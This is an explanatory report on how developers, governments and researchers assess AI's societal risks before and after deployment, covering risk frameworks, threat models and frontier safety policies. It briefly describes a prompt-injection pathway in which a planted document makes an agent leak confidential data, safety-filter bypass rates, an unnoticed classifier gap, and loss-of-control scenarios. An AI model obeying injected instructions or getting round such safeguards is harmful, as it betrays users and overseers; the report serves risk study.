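# Assessing the societal risks of AI before deployment, in government planning and after deployment

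## What is assessed, when and by whom

Societal risk assessment for artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating what harm an AI system could do to a society, preparing for that harm, and later measuring how much of it occurred. The companies that build AI models, called developers, do part of this work before deployment, that is, before they make a system available for use outside the company. Governments do another part when they plan for emergencies and economic change. Once people are using a system, regulators and researchers try to find out what it has done.

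A societal-scale risk is the chance of harm to many people, or to institutions and systems on which a society depends, such as payments, elections and hospitals. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, sorts the risks of the most capable AI into five groups. Three of them (crime and misuse, corrupted information, and failures in critical systems) have already done considerable harm. The fourth group, effects on jobs, education and the way people think, builds up slowly. The fifth is catastrophe, including loss of control over highly autonomous systems. According to the report, nobody yet understands well enough what could trigger such a catastrophe.

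The related term "systemic risk" has two meanings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, uses it for risks that result from widespread use of AI across society and the economy. The European Union's AI Act uses it for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, however the harm comes about.

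### Why one model carries different risks in two countries

Risk combines the likelihood of a harmful event with its severity. Disaster researchers break it down further into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. *Understanding disaster risk*, on the United Nations reference site PreventionWeb, gives the usual definitions. A hazard is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause loss. Exposure covers the people and property in its path, and vulnerability covers the conditions that make them easier to harm. An earthquake under an empty desert is a hazard with almost no exposure, so the risk is small.

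For AI, exposure is the number of people, conversations, decisions or systems that could be harmed. Suppose a language model writes fluent scam messages in any language, and two countries have 25 million people each (the figures are invented). In the first, 20 million people pay by phone and transfers are instant. Each of them gets one scam message a year, one message in 1,000 succeeds, and each victim loses $200. That makes 20,000 victims and a loss of $4 million a year.

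In the second country only 5 million people pay by phone, and banks hold any first payment to a new recipient for a day. One message in 5,000 succeeds, and the banks recover half the money. That makes 1,000 victims and a loss of $100,000.

The same model leads to losses that differ by a factor of forty. Exposure accounts for a factor of four, harm per exposure (the number of harmful events divided by exposure) for a factor of five, and recovery of the money for the remaining factor of two. The banks' ability to recover money is an example of coping capacity, the resources for absorbing, responding to and recovering from a shock just after it happens. The one-day hold is an example of adaptive capacity, the policies and investments that reduce the likelihood or severity of harm over the medium and long term.

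Real differences in exposure are at least as large. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that more than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Exposure can still be high where use is low, because an AI-generated scam message can reach someone who has never opened a chatbot.

A laboratory test of the scam-writing model would give the same score for both countries. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes country-level indicators to measure what such a test leaves out. Researchers use the term "context gap" for the shortage of assessments that cover users and society as well as the model.

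### Three decisions and the people who make them

Before deployment, the developer usually decides whether to release the system and with what safeguards. The decision is often to release it with conditions. In 2025, for example, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices build biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system or offers it to others, whether or not it trained the model, has to make a similar decision for its own setting. A hospital that buys a tool for sorting emergency patients knows things about its wards that the developer does not.

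Outside evaluators and government testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, also test models, mostly with whatever access the developer grants. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), partly because OpenAI worked with a range of external testers. Regulators mostly set the conditions around the decision. California, for example, requires developers to be transparent about their safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage risks. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found few outside checks on whether developers followed these frameworks, and no standard form of audit.

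Government planners in ministries responsible for health, energy, employment or civil emergencies ask what the country should prepare. They have no single model to examine, and their plans have to work for systems that foreign companies have not yet built. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries against 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most countries had a responsible body, a policy and a coordinating office, but they were weaker on technical evaluation and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The indicators record arrangements that a country has made public, so a high score is weak evidence of how those arrangements would perform in a crisis.

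Technical researchers have also lately given planning more weight. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) added societal resilience to the second *Singapore Consensus* on research priorities for AI safety, as a fourth area of research beside risk assessment, development and control. They did so because they took the growing number of incidents as proof that prevention alone is insufficient.

Assessment after deployment examines the effects an AI system has had. Developers and deployers decide whether to change or withdraw the system, and regulators decide whether to intervene. They draw on usage records, field studies, national statistics and incident databases, which collect events in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. Researchers have the difficult task of estimating what would have happened without the system. Companies hold much of the evidence, and policymakers have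 limited access to information about how developers and deployers monitor risks.

| Stage | Decision | Who makes it | Who supplies evidence | Who is usually absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Release or hold back; which safeguards | Developers; deployers for their own use; regulators set conditions | Developers' test teams, outside evaluators, government testing institutes | People affected who are not customers; planners in the countries of use |
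| Government planning | What to fund, stockpile, rehearse or legislate | Planning ministries, cabinets, legislatures | Researchers, forecasters, statistical offices, testing institutes | Affected communities; often the deployers who run the services at risk |
| After deployment | Keep, change, restrict or withdraw | Developers, deployers, regulators, courts | Developers and deployers (usage records), researchers, incident databases | People harmed who do not know that AI was involved |

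The last column is a judgement about who holds information and who is invited to take part, and there are exceptions. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) reports a similar pattern with earlier technologies, where critics found that public engagement exercises stayed at the margins while the main commitments were made elsewhere, often earlier. Leaving people out is unfair and also loses information. People who receive scam calls, unlike a test team in another country, know which scripts work on their neighbours.

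How much weight each stage should carry depends on the harm. Qiao and colleagues prioritize quick response and containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast, and long monitoring and early adjustment for slow, cumulative ones. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, they want tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds fixed in advance, because evidence gathered after deployment would come too late.

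### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a researcher at Aston University in Britain, described a drawback of early assessment in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change while it is young, but nobody yet knows enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

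*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, legislators and engineers could easily have changed the car's design and use, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Decades later the pollution was obvious, but other technologies had developed around the car, so changing any one of them meant changing many others.

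AI policy faces the same problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data leaves people unprotected. Policymakers have less time with AI than they had with cars. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found that some AI-related provisions in US federal law took more than a year to go from proposal to enactment, including one that took 664 days. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 fewer than 100 days after GPT-5.

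Two older institutions tried to inform decisions before they were made. One of them, environmental impact assessment, did this project by project. The US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of a major action, and the alternatives to it, before they go ahead. This suits a dam, because the site and the river are known in advance. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose AI model, which has no fixed site and whose developer may not know what people will use it for.

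Technology assessment examined the likely consequences of whole technologies. The US Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on these consequences, and stopped funding the office in 1995. The office could inform legislators but had no power to delay or alter a technology.

Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting. He advised preferring decisions whose mistakes people can find quickly and undo easily. Much of current AI practice fits this advice. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict it or switch it off, but it cannot recall a model after releasing the weights (the learned numbers that make it work) for anyone to download. Plans for rollback and shutdown also make mistakes easier to undo.

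Croy objects that correctability costs money, and without some forecast nobody can tell how much to buy. Nobody in 1908 could have priced a system for monitoring exhaust fumes. Croy's answer is that foresight comes in degrees. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to predict than those of the petrol car in 1908, because so much was already known about cars. That seems the better description of AI as well. Each new model resembles the previous one in many respects, so records of how people used the last model are evidence about the next. This evidence is weaker when a model gains an ability that its predecessors lacked, which is when a forecast would be most useful.

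### Where governance documents place the risks

Laws and official guidance show roughly which stages and harms governments attend to. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *The MIT AI Governance Map* classifies more than 1,000 laws, standards and similar documents. They come from a 23 March 2026 snapshot of AGORA, an archive maintained by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Most of the documents are American, and most of the American ones are federal.

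CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a pilot in which the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to read the rest. The model judged how far each document covered six stages in the life of an AI system, taken from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD): planning and design, collecting and processing data, building the model, verifying it, deploying it, and operating and monitoring it.

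Risks came up most often in connection with deployment and with operation and monitoring. Five risks appeared at all six stages: security weaknesses, unreliable performance, governance failure, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. Societal risks, and risks specific to the most advanced AI, tended to be under-represented across the stages or confined to a few. The MIT AI Risk Initiative interprets this as a tendency to control AI late, and recommends more attention to socioeconomic risks when developers collect data. That would help with biased training data but would do less about job losses, which depend largely on how employers use the finished system.

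The follow-up by Hung and colleagues shows that the coverage is thin. They reviewed 684 US federal documents, enacted and proposed, whose last major activity was between January 2020 and January 2026. Security weaknesses appear in 332 of them and unreliable performance in 261, but inequality and declining job quality appear in 36, and the concentration of power in 21. Sixteen mention the devaluation of human work and creativity, and none of these sets out detailed measures against it.

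Hung and colleagues also compared the documents with a survey of 272 experts. The typical expert rated finance "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of 24 AI risks, including fraud, yet only 20% of the documents that discuss AI-enabled fraud mention the finance sector.

These counts measure attention, which is a poor proxy for protection. AGORA mostly leaves out general laws, so banking rules and employment law do not count unless they mention AI. A minor bill also counts as much as a major executive order. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the language model overstates coverage in documents that use the vocabulary of governance. That error could inflate the figure for governance failure, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 332 to 36.

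A smaller exercise, scored by one person, suggests that the pattern is not only American. In *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, Covi Franklin (2026) scored 21 governance instruments, including European Union law, and found that they barely address economic and societal risks. Only 2% of the scores reflected provisions backed by enforcement.

The OECD's six stages follow a product from design to use, and none covers a ministry's planning for how many fraud investigators or hospital beds it will need. Such a plan would score low at every stage, and it would not be in AGORA if it never mentioned AI.

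## Causal models of how AI could harm a society

A causal model of harm traces the steps by which some property of an AI system, such as skill at writing persuasive text, leads to damage. Assessors can build one before anybody has been hurt and use it to decide which steps to measure and where a safeguard might stop the harm. Researchers have proposed several of these models since 2023. Most classify risks, and few include numerical estimates.

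### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, divides the evaluation of generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video) into three layers. Capability evaluation examines the AI system and its parts, for example by counting false statements in a model's answers. Human interaction evaluation examines people using the system. Systemic impact evaluation examines the wider setting the system is embedded in, such as an economy, a hospital or the natural environment.

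The main example is misinformation. A capability test can show that a model often produces false statements. Whether people believe them depends on who is reading and whether the application labels AI-generated content, which has to be studied through experiments with people. Whether false beliefs then damage public knowledge depends on how a society shares information and whether it has institutions people trust, such as fact-checkers. A model that rarely makes mistakes could do more damage than an error-prone one if far more people rely on it.

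The approach comes from safety engineering. Engineers who handled hazardous materials used to examine each component separately, list the ways it could fail, and treat the combined list as an assessment of the whole plant. That works poorly where people and software interact freely. Some effects also appear only at scale. A harm too small to detect in any one conversation may show up across a population, and writing may become more uniform when millions of people use the same model.

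Assessors can work on all the layers at once, but the direct effects on a society may not be known until after deployment. Weidinger and colleagues suggest relying on forecasts and experience with comparable technologies until then.

They also collected the safety evaluations known to them and their reviewers up to 10 October 2023, counting only those already applied to a generative AI system. Most belonged to the capability layer. Evaluations of human interaction and systemic impact were rare, which they called the context gap. Coverage within the capability layer was also uneven. Three quarters of all the evaluations dealt with text and none with video. Of 83 evaluations of how systems represent social groups, about 17% covered the link between gender and occupation, while age, religion and social class got little attention. The survey is three years old and was never exhaustive, but newer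 evidence points the same way. *Beyond Risk* (Fourie, 2025) cites a preliminary finding by Griffin and Jacobs, who analysed just over 100 safety evaluations, that no single evaluation could reliably show an AI system's effect on society.

*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) divides social impacts into two groups, where Weidinger and colleagues use three. The first group has seven categories that assessors can examine in a "base system", meaning one with no set application: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, privacy, financial cost, environmental cost, and the labour of the people who prepare data and moderate content. The second has five categories that assessors can examine only in a social setting: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration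 of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystems and the environment.

Each category on the first list connects to at least one on the second. For instance, a developer can measure how often a model associates a nationality with crime, but finding out whether the model has made discrimination worse requires studying the employers or landlords who used it. The split is practical because a developer can work through the first list alone. However, it makes it easy to overlook the middle layer of the DeepMind scheme, experiments with people, which a developer can also run before deployment.

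Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, used the seven base-system categories to check what evaluators report. They examined 186 reports that developers published at release and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it was declining on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more rigorously, but they cannot report authoritatively on costs or the treatment of content moderators. Developers said in interviews that they gave such disclosures low priority unless the disclosures helped with sales or legal compliance.

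Reuel and colleagues left out the five social categories because these depend on how people deploy a model, so their results do not measure the context gap. The results show, however, that assessment is patchy even where a developer could do it alone.

### Sorting harms by who is accountable

Layers help an assessor decide what to measure, but not who should act on the result. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts societal-scale harms by accountability. It borrows from fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from the event they want to avoid and split the possibilities at each branch so that every case is covered. In *TASRA*, that event is societal-scale harm caused by AI technology. Five questions follow, and a "yes" to one leads to the next.

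| Question | If the answer is no | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is one identifiable group mainly accountable for the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility | Many firms' trading programs interact and crash a market |
| Did its creators expect a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected | Someone finds an unforeseen use for a research prototype |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected | A popular product creates problems and solves them only for its users |
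| Did they intend harm? | Type 4: wilful indifference | A company accepts misinformation as a side effect of profit |
| Were they acting for a state? | Type 5: criminal weaponisation | Terrorists build an AI system to attack people |

A "yes" to the last question gives Type 6, state weaponisation, which includes the use of AI in war.

In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market within minutes. People later reversed the damage. A test of any one algorithm would probably have missed the problem, because it came from the algorithms' interaction.

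Critch and Russell extend the idea with a story about a "production web". Companies automate their management to keep up with competitors, then trade mainly with other automated companies because these respond faster. Eventually the automated companies supply one another with everything they need, and people depend on them too heavily to switch them off. Critch and Russell describe a mechanism but don't estimate how likely it is. The story is useful mainly because most work on catastrophic risk had assumed a single misbehaving system, whereas here every company might be using software that does what its owner wants.

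A classification can cover every harm without being useful. Critch and Russell give the example of sorting harms by whether they occurred on a prime-numbered day of the month. Their own tree is useful because it suggests remedies. For example, where no one group is accountable, liability is hard to assign, so the remedy has to be rules that bind all the firms involved. The tree is harder to apply when intentions are private or disputed, as they often are. An assessor also has to decide whose intentions count when a criminal runs scams with an ordinary commercial model that someone else created.

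### Where a society can interrupt the chain

A classification by origin leaves out what happens between release and damage. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes that sequence in five steps, using the example of spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to a particular person). The first two steps are development, when someone builds the model, and diffusion, when it becomes available. The third is use, when a criminal has the model write emails to employees of an arms manufacturer. The fourth is initial harm, when an email works and the criminal gets into the company's files. The fifth is impact, when the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

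There is a chance to intervene before each step. Early on, a developer can train the model to refuse such requests, or restrict who has access to it. Bernardi and colleagues call these capability-modifying interventions. The three later kinds, which they call adaptation, leave the model as it is:

- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly. The manufacturer could hide its employees' contact details, and the state could make punishment more credible.
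- Defence lowers the chance that the attempt succeeds, for instance through staff training or by letting very few people open sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage after a success. The company could keep some false documents on its servers, so that a thief cannot tell which ones to trust.

The case for adaptation rests partly on the falling cost of building AI. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took at least $4.6 million of computing by one estimate. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As more people become able to build a given capability, controlling all of them becomes impractical, and most people would not want a government to try. Restrictions also block good uses, since a model without knowledge of virology is less useful to medical students as well as to terrorists.

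Climate policy makes the same distinction between cutting emissions and adapting to the warming that happens anyway. About 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. Some adaptation happens spontaneously, but Bernardi and colleagues argue that it usually needs planning. For example, pedestrian deaths in Britain fell partly because pedestrians became more careful, but also because of speed limits and safety campaigns.

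Adaptation shifts work and expense from developers to everyone else, including the places that can least afford it. A later section covers indicators of vulnerability and capacity, which are meant to measure how countries differ in their ability to take this on. Bernardi and colleagues themselves present adaptation as a complement to controls on models.

An invented example puts numbers on the chain. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year to break into large companies, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $10 million. The expected annual loss is the number of attempts, times the success rate, times the loss per success:

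100 × 0.02 × $10 million = $20 million

With help from an AI model the success rate rises to 5%, and the expected loss rises to $50 million. Then the companies get better at recovery and halve the loss from each break-in:

100 × 0.05 × $5 million = $25 million

The model is the same in the last two cases. Better recovery would also have reduced losses without AI, from $20 million to $10 million. The loss that AI adds has therefore fallen from $30 million to $15 million, but companies still lose more than they would with better recovery and no model.

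A test of the success rate alone can miss other changes in risk. If AI makes attempts cheaper and their number doubles to 200, the expected loss returns to $50 million even though the success rate is unchanged. Observed losses also vary by chance. At the original 2% rate, if attempts succeed or fail independently, about one year in twenty would have five or more successes, so one bad year is weak evidence that AI raised the rate.

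### Probabilistic risk assessment

Real assessments seldom have such clean inputs. Nuclear and aerospace engineers also lacked data on rare accidents, so they developed probabilistic risk assessment. They break an accident into a sequence of events, estimate the probability of each, and combine the probabilities. In a nuclear plant, this shows which sequences are most likely to damage the reactor core and where an extra safeguard would help most.

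*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to general-purpose AI. Engineers know the failure rates of a power grid's transformers and breakers and can combine them. A neural network has no comparable parts, and its future uses have no track record, so the adapted method relies on structured judgement, with estimates given in broad bands. It also favours coverage over depth, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

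To find hazards, assessors work through a list of the system's "aspects", which fall into four categories. Capabilities are things the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is the information it has about sensitive fields such as biology. Affordances are the connections and surroundings that let it act, such as internet access. Impact domains are what the harm affects, from people's bodies to ecosystems.

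For each aspect, the assessors imagine it at the highest level plausible for this system, hold the others fixed, and ask what new harms become possible. They look for harms from competence, where the system succeeds at something nobody should want, and from incompetence, where it fails at something people rely on. For reasoning ability, the framework's examples include a novel scam that nets about $20 million and a flawed causal model that leads to disastrous decisions at a nuclear power plant. More thorough versions of the assessment also consider aspects in combination, since detailed knowledge of cybersecurity, for example, is more dangerous in a system that has privileged access to a network.

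**Tracing pathways.** The assessors then write out how each hazard could lead to harm. They can work forwards from an aspect of the system or backwards from a disaster, and doing both helps expose steps that one direction misses. One of the paper's pathways starts with an AI agent that can add outside documents to its own reference library. An attacker supplies a document with hidden instructions. The agent later retrieves it to answer a routine question and forwards confidential data to someone who should not have it.

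Harms can also grow as they spread, and Wisakanto and colleagues provide a vocabulary for describing this. Suppose a diagnostic system makes slightly more errors for one group of patients. The errors accumulate with use, recur across hospitals that have adopted similar models, and become harder to remove as medical practice adapts to the tool.

**Rating severity and likelihood.** For each of the six levels of severity, the table gives the number of deaths at which it begins and one of the framework's reference events.

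| Level | Deaths, at least | Reference event |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 | The attacks of 11 September 2001 |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | The Second World War |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | A third world war |

The boundaries above level 1 come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (each the sum of the two before it), with rounding: 21, then 21 × 34 = 714, then 714 × 55 = 39,270, and so on. The bands widen at higher levels because AI's effects can cascade from a local incident to a global one.

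Likelihood has nine levels. The top one covers chances of 1 in 10 or more, and those below it each cover a tenfold range, except for a bottom level reserved for things that are practically impossible. To place a scenario, assessors break it into conditional steps:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

With invented values of 50%, 20% and 3%, the result is 0.3%, or 3 in 1,000. A standard table then combines likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. If the harm would be "severe", this scenario gets a 5. It would get a 4 if the probability were ten times lower, so one moderate error changes the risk level little. But errors in the same direction multiply, so if three estimates are each three times too high, the result is 27 times too high.

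Broad bands also hide changes that matter. The scale has to cover world wars, so it is poorly suited to detecting whether fraud has doubled. In the phishing example above, the expected losses of $20 million, $50 million and $25 million all fall within the lowest severity band, which runs from $10 million to $200 million. A loss of that size within a year is very likely in each case, so all three score 4, the same as a chance between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 of a "devastating" event.

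For every scenario, assessors record their evidence, their assumptions, and how much their answer would change if an important assumption were wrong. If testers got past a model's safety filter in 30% of attempts, for example, assessors would treat that as partial evidence about one step in the scenario and consider how closely the test resembled real conditions. Team members make their estimates independently. If the estimates differ widely, they compare reasons, revise their estimates, and adopt the highest one that still seems well justified.

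The final document, a report card, gives a risk level for each group of aspects. It also groups the scenarios under six kinds of societal breakdown: social cohesion, the economy, critical infrastructure, government, the environment and public health. It comes with a count of all scenarios and a log of the reasoning. The headline figures are maximums, because an average could hide a grave scenario among mild ones. However, the maximum tends to rise with the number of scenarios considered, so a thorough assessment may make a system look worse than a cursory one would.

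Little of this has been tested in practice. In 2025 the tool was an early spreadsheet version in initial trials with users, and the case studies were still being planned. Experts from high-risk industries who reviewed the tool liked how it breaks complex scenarios into steps, and asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before they start. Their approval shows that the procedure makes sense to people who know the field, but not whether two teams would give the same model the same levels, or whether those levels would match later harm. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that estimates for unprecedented events may not be perfectly reproducible and are difficult to validate. They also note that a deep assessment takes more time and expertise than some organisations have, and that developers often withhold the technical details it needs.

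Other quantitative work addresses parts of the problem. Wisakanto and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Murray and colleagues on having experts translate benchmark results into probabilities for steps in a risk pathway. They consider Bayesian networks particularly promising for pathways that overlap. In these diagrams, the probability of each event depends on the events leading to it. If a bank fraud and a power cut begin with the same stolen password, treating them as independent understates the chance that they happen together.

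### Can anyone compare these harms?

In *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation*, Berman, Cooper and colleagues (2024) object to listing harms in advance. They argue that harm depends on the particular application and community, so any general list is incomplete and predictions based on it are hard to verify. Setting out harms side by side in a taxonomy also makes them look separable and comparable, as though someone, in practice usually the developer, could accept more of one harm in exchange for less of another.

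Berman and colleagues give the example of Indigenous languages. Most taxonomies would treat a model's worse performance in these languages as a defect, and the obvious remedy is to collect more language data. But some Māori and Australian Aboriginal communities put more weight on controlling their cultural knowledge and passing it to the next generation than on access to language technology. Collecting more data to improve the model would worsen their loss of control over that knowledge. Berman and colleagues see no common scale a developer could use to weigh the two harms, and say the communities should lead the decision.

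The objection applies most strongly to probabilistic risk assessment, which explicitly puts different harms on a common scale. The lowest severity level begins at one death, $10 million of damage, or 300 people out of work for a year. The objection mostly doesn't apply to Bernardi and colleagues' chain, since someone can use it to look for interventions without ranking one harm against another. Fourie also objects that risk frameworks leave out benefits. The European Union's AI Act, for example, has no mechanism for assessing a system's benefits to society alongside its risks. A community deciding about language data would presumably want to consider both.

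As an alternative, Berman and colleagues propose first establishing representative governance bodies with real authority over deployment, then monitoring what happens. They leave the practical details for others. The proposal suits harms that appear early and are reversible, but is much weaker for sudden or permanent ones. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that waiting for evidence of harm creates a systematic blind spot, and that a very high standard of proof can itself lead governments to neglect serious risks. The proposal also depends on governance being in place, and most of the countries that Qiao and colleagues assessed lack stable arrangements even for reporting incidents.

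A structured list also lets other people see what is missing from it. Without one, assessors tend to return to the risks they already know, and nobody can tell whether they considered the others. Developers also make trade-offs whenever they release a model, whether or not they write them down. An explicit exchange rate between deaths and dollars is uncomfortable to read, but critics can dispute it.

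The two sides are closer than they first appear, because listing pathways and ranking them are separate tasks. Engineers are well placed to do much of the listing, but ranking involves values, and on that Berman and colleagues have the better argument. They accept that taxonomies can usefully inform governance, for instance by helping to identify who has a stake in a decision. Wisakanto and colleagues let whoever commissions an assessment, such as a regulator or a community council, replace the standard categories of societal harm with their own, although the severity scale would keep its built-in exchange rates between harms.

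## What developers, deployers and regulators assess before release

A developer has to decide whether to release a model in light of a list of possible harms. Outsiders learn about that decision mostly from documents such as companies' safety frameworks and risk reports, which some laws now require. These documents are good evidence of what a company had to do and what it disclosed, but much weaker evidence that its judgement was right.

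Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, read the report and some non-public material. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim. The risk may still have been very low, but someone who read only Anthropic's report would have had little way to check.

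### From risk domain to release decision

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published procedure for handling the most dangerous abilities of its most advanced ("frontier") models. It covers a few risk domains, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. For each domain, the developer describes a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would need stronger protection. The developer tests its models against the threshold, adds safeguards if a model has reached it, and then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

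OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three domains: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, because it could do damage while still inside the company.

OpenAI's Astra model went through these steps in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, disclosed early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Staff ran more evaluations, and two weeks later OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it was. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could discover new security flaws on its own and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. The company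 strengthened its safeguards and has since released the model. The safeguards included monitoring that added about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows a similar sequence. Its thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels, and the April 2026 version added a further set, Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains. An internal body must approve a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough, before Google deploys the model broadly. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the new version as an improvement that still relies on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

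Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for four threats and commits the company to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025; rewrite under way in August 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Domains | Known types of chemical and biological weapon; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
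| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance body |

All three leave the final decision inside the company. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies, and only eight of them included conditions for halting development.

### Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

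Some thresholds are much harder to test than Astra's. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if the speed of AI progress has doubled, or the company expects it to double, plausibly because of automation.

"Doubled" here means two years' progress in one year. If more computing power and better algorithms together normally produce a ninefold scale-up each year, doubling the rate of progress would produce an 81-fold scale-up in a year (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

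No single test measures this. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule the threshold out with confidence, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated by August, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to be informative.

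METR then reviewed that August report with access to extensive non-public data, and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it was plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, its documentation for the newly released Claude Mythos 5.2 had put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other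 is about the direction of the company's research. A reader who checked only the model's documentation would have missed the more important finding.

Safeguards can also be weaker than a company believes. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its classifiers, the software that screens conversations for dangerous content, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The company raised its estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons for that period. Its earlier reports, though presumably written in good faith, were wrong about this.

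Anthropic has also changed what it commits to do after a model crosses a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before models reached the next level. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. It reasons that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

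Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, but it remains free to pause at other times. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company announced it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The pause shows that a company can hold back when its policy leaves the choice open, though Anthropic could also end the pause at its own discretion.

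### Harms outside the thresholds

These frameworks cover a small part of what this report calls societal-scale risk. Anthropic's policy addresses only catastrophes, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. The company deals with other harms through its usage rules and its research on social effects, neither of which includes a threshold for deciding whether to release a model.

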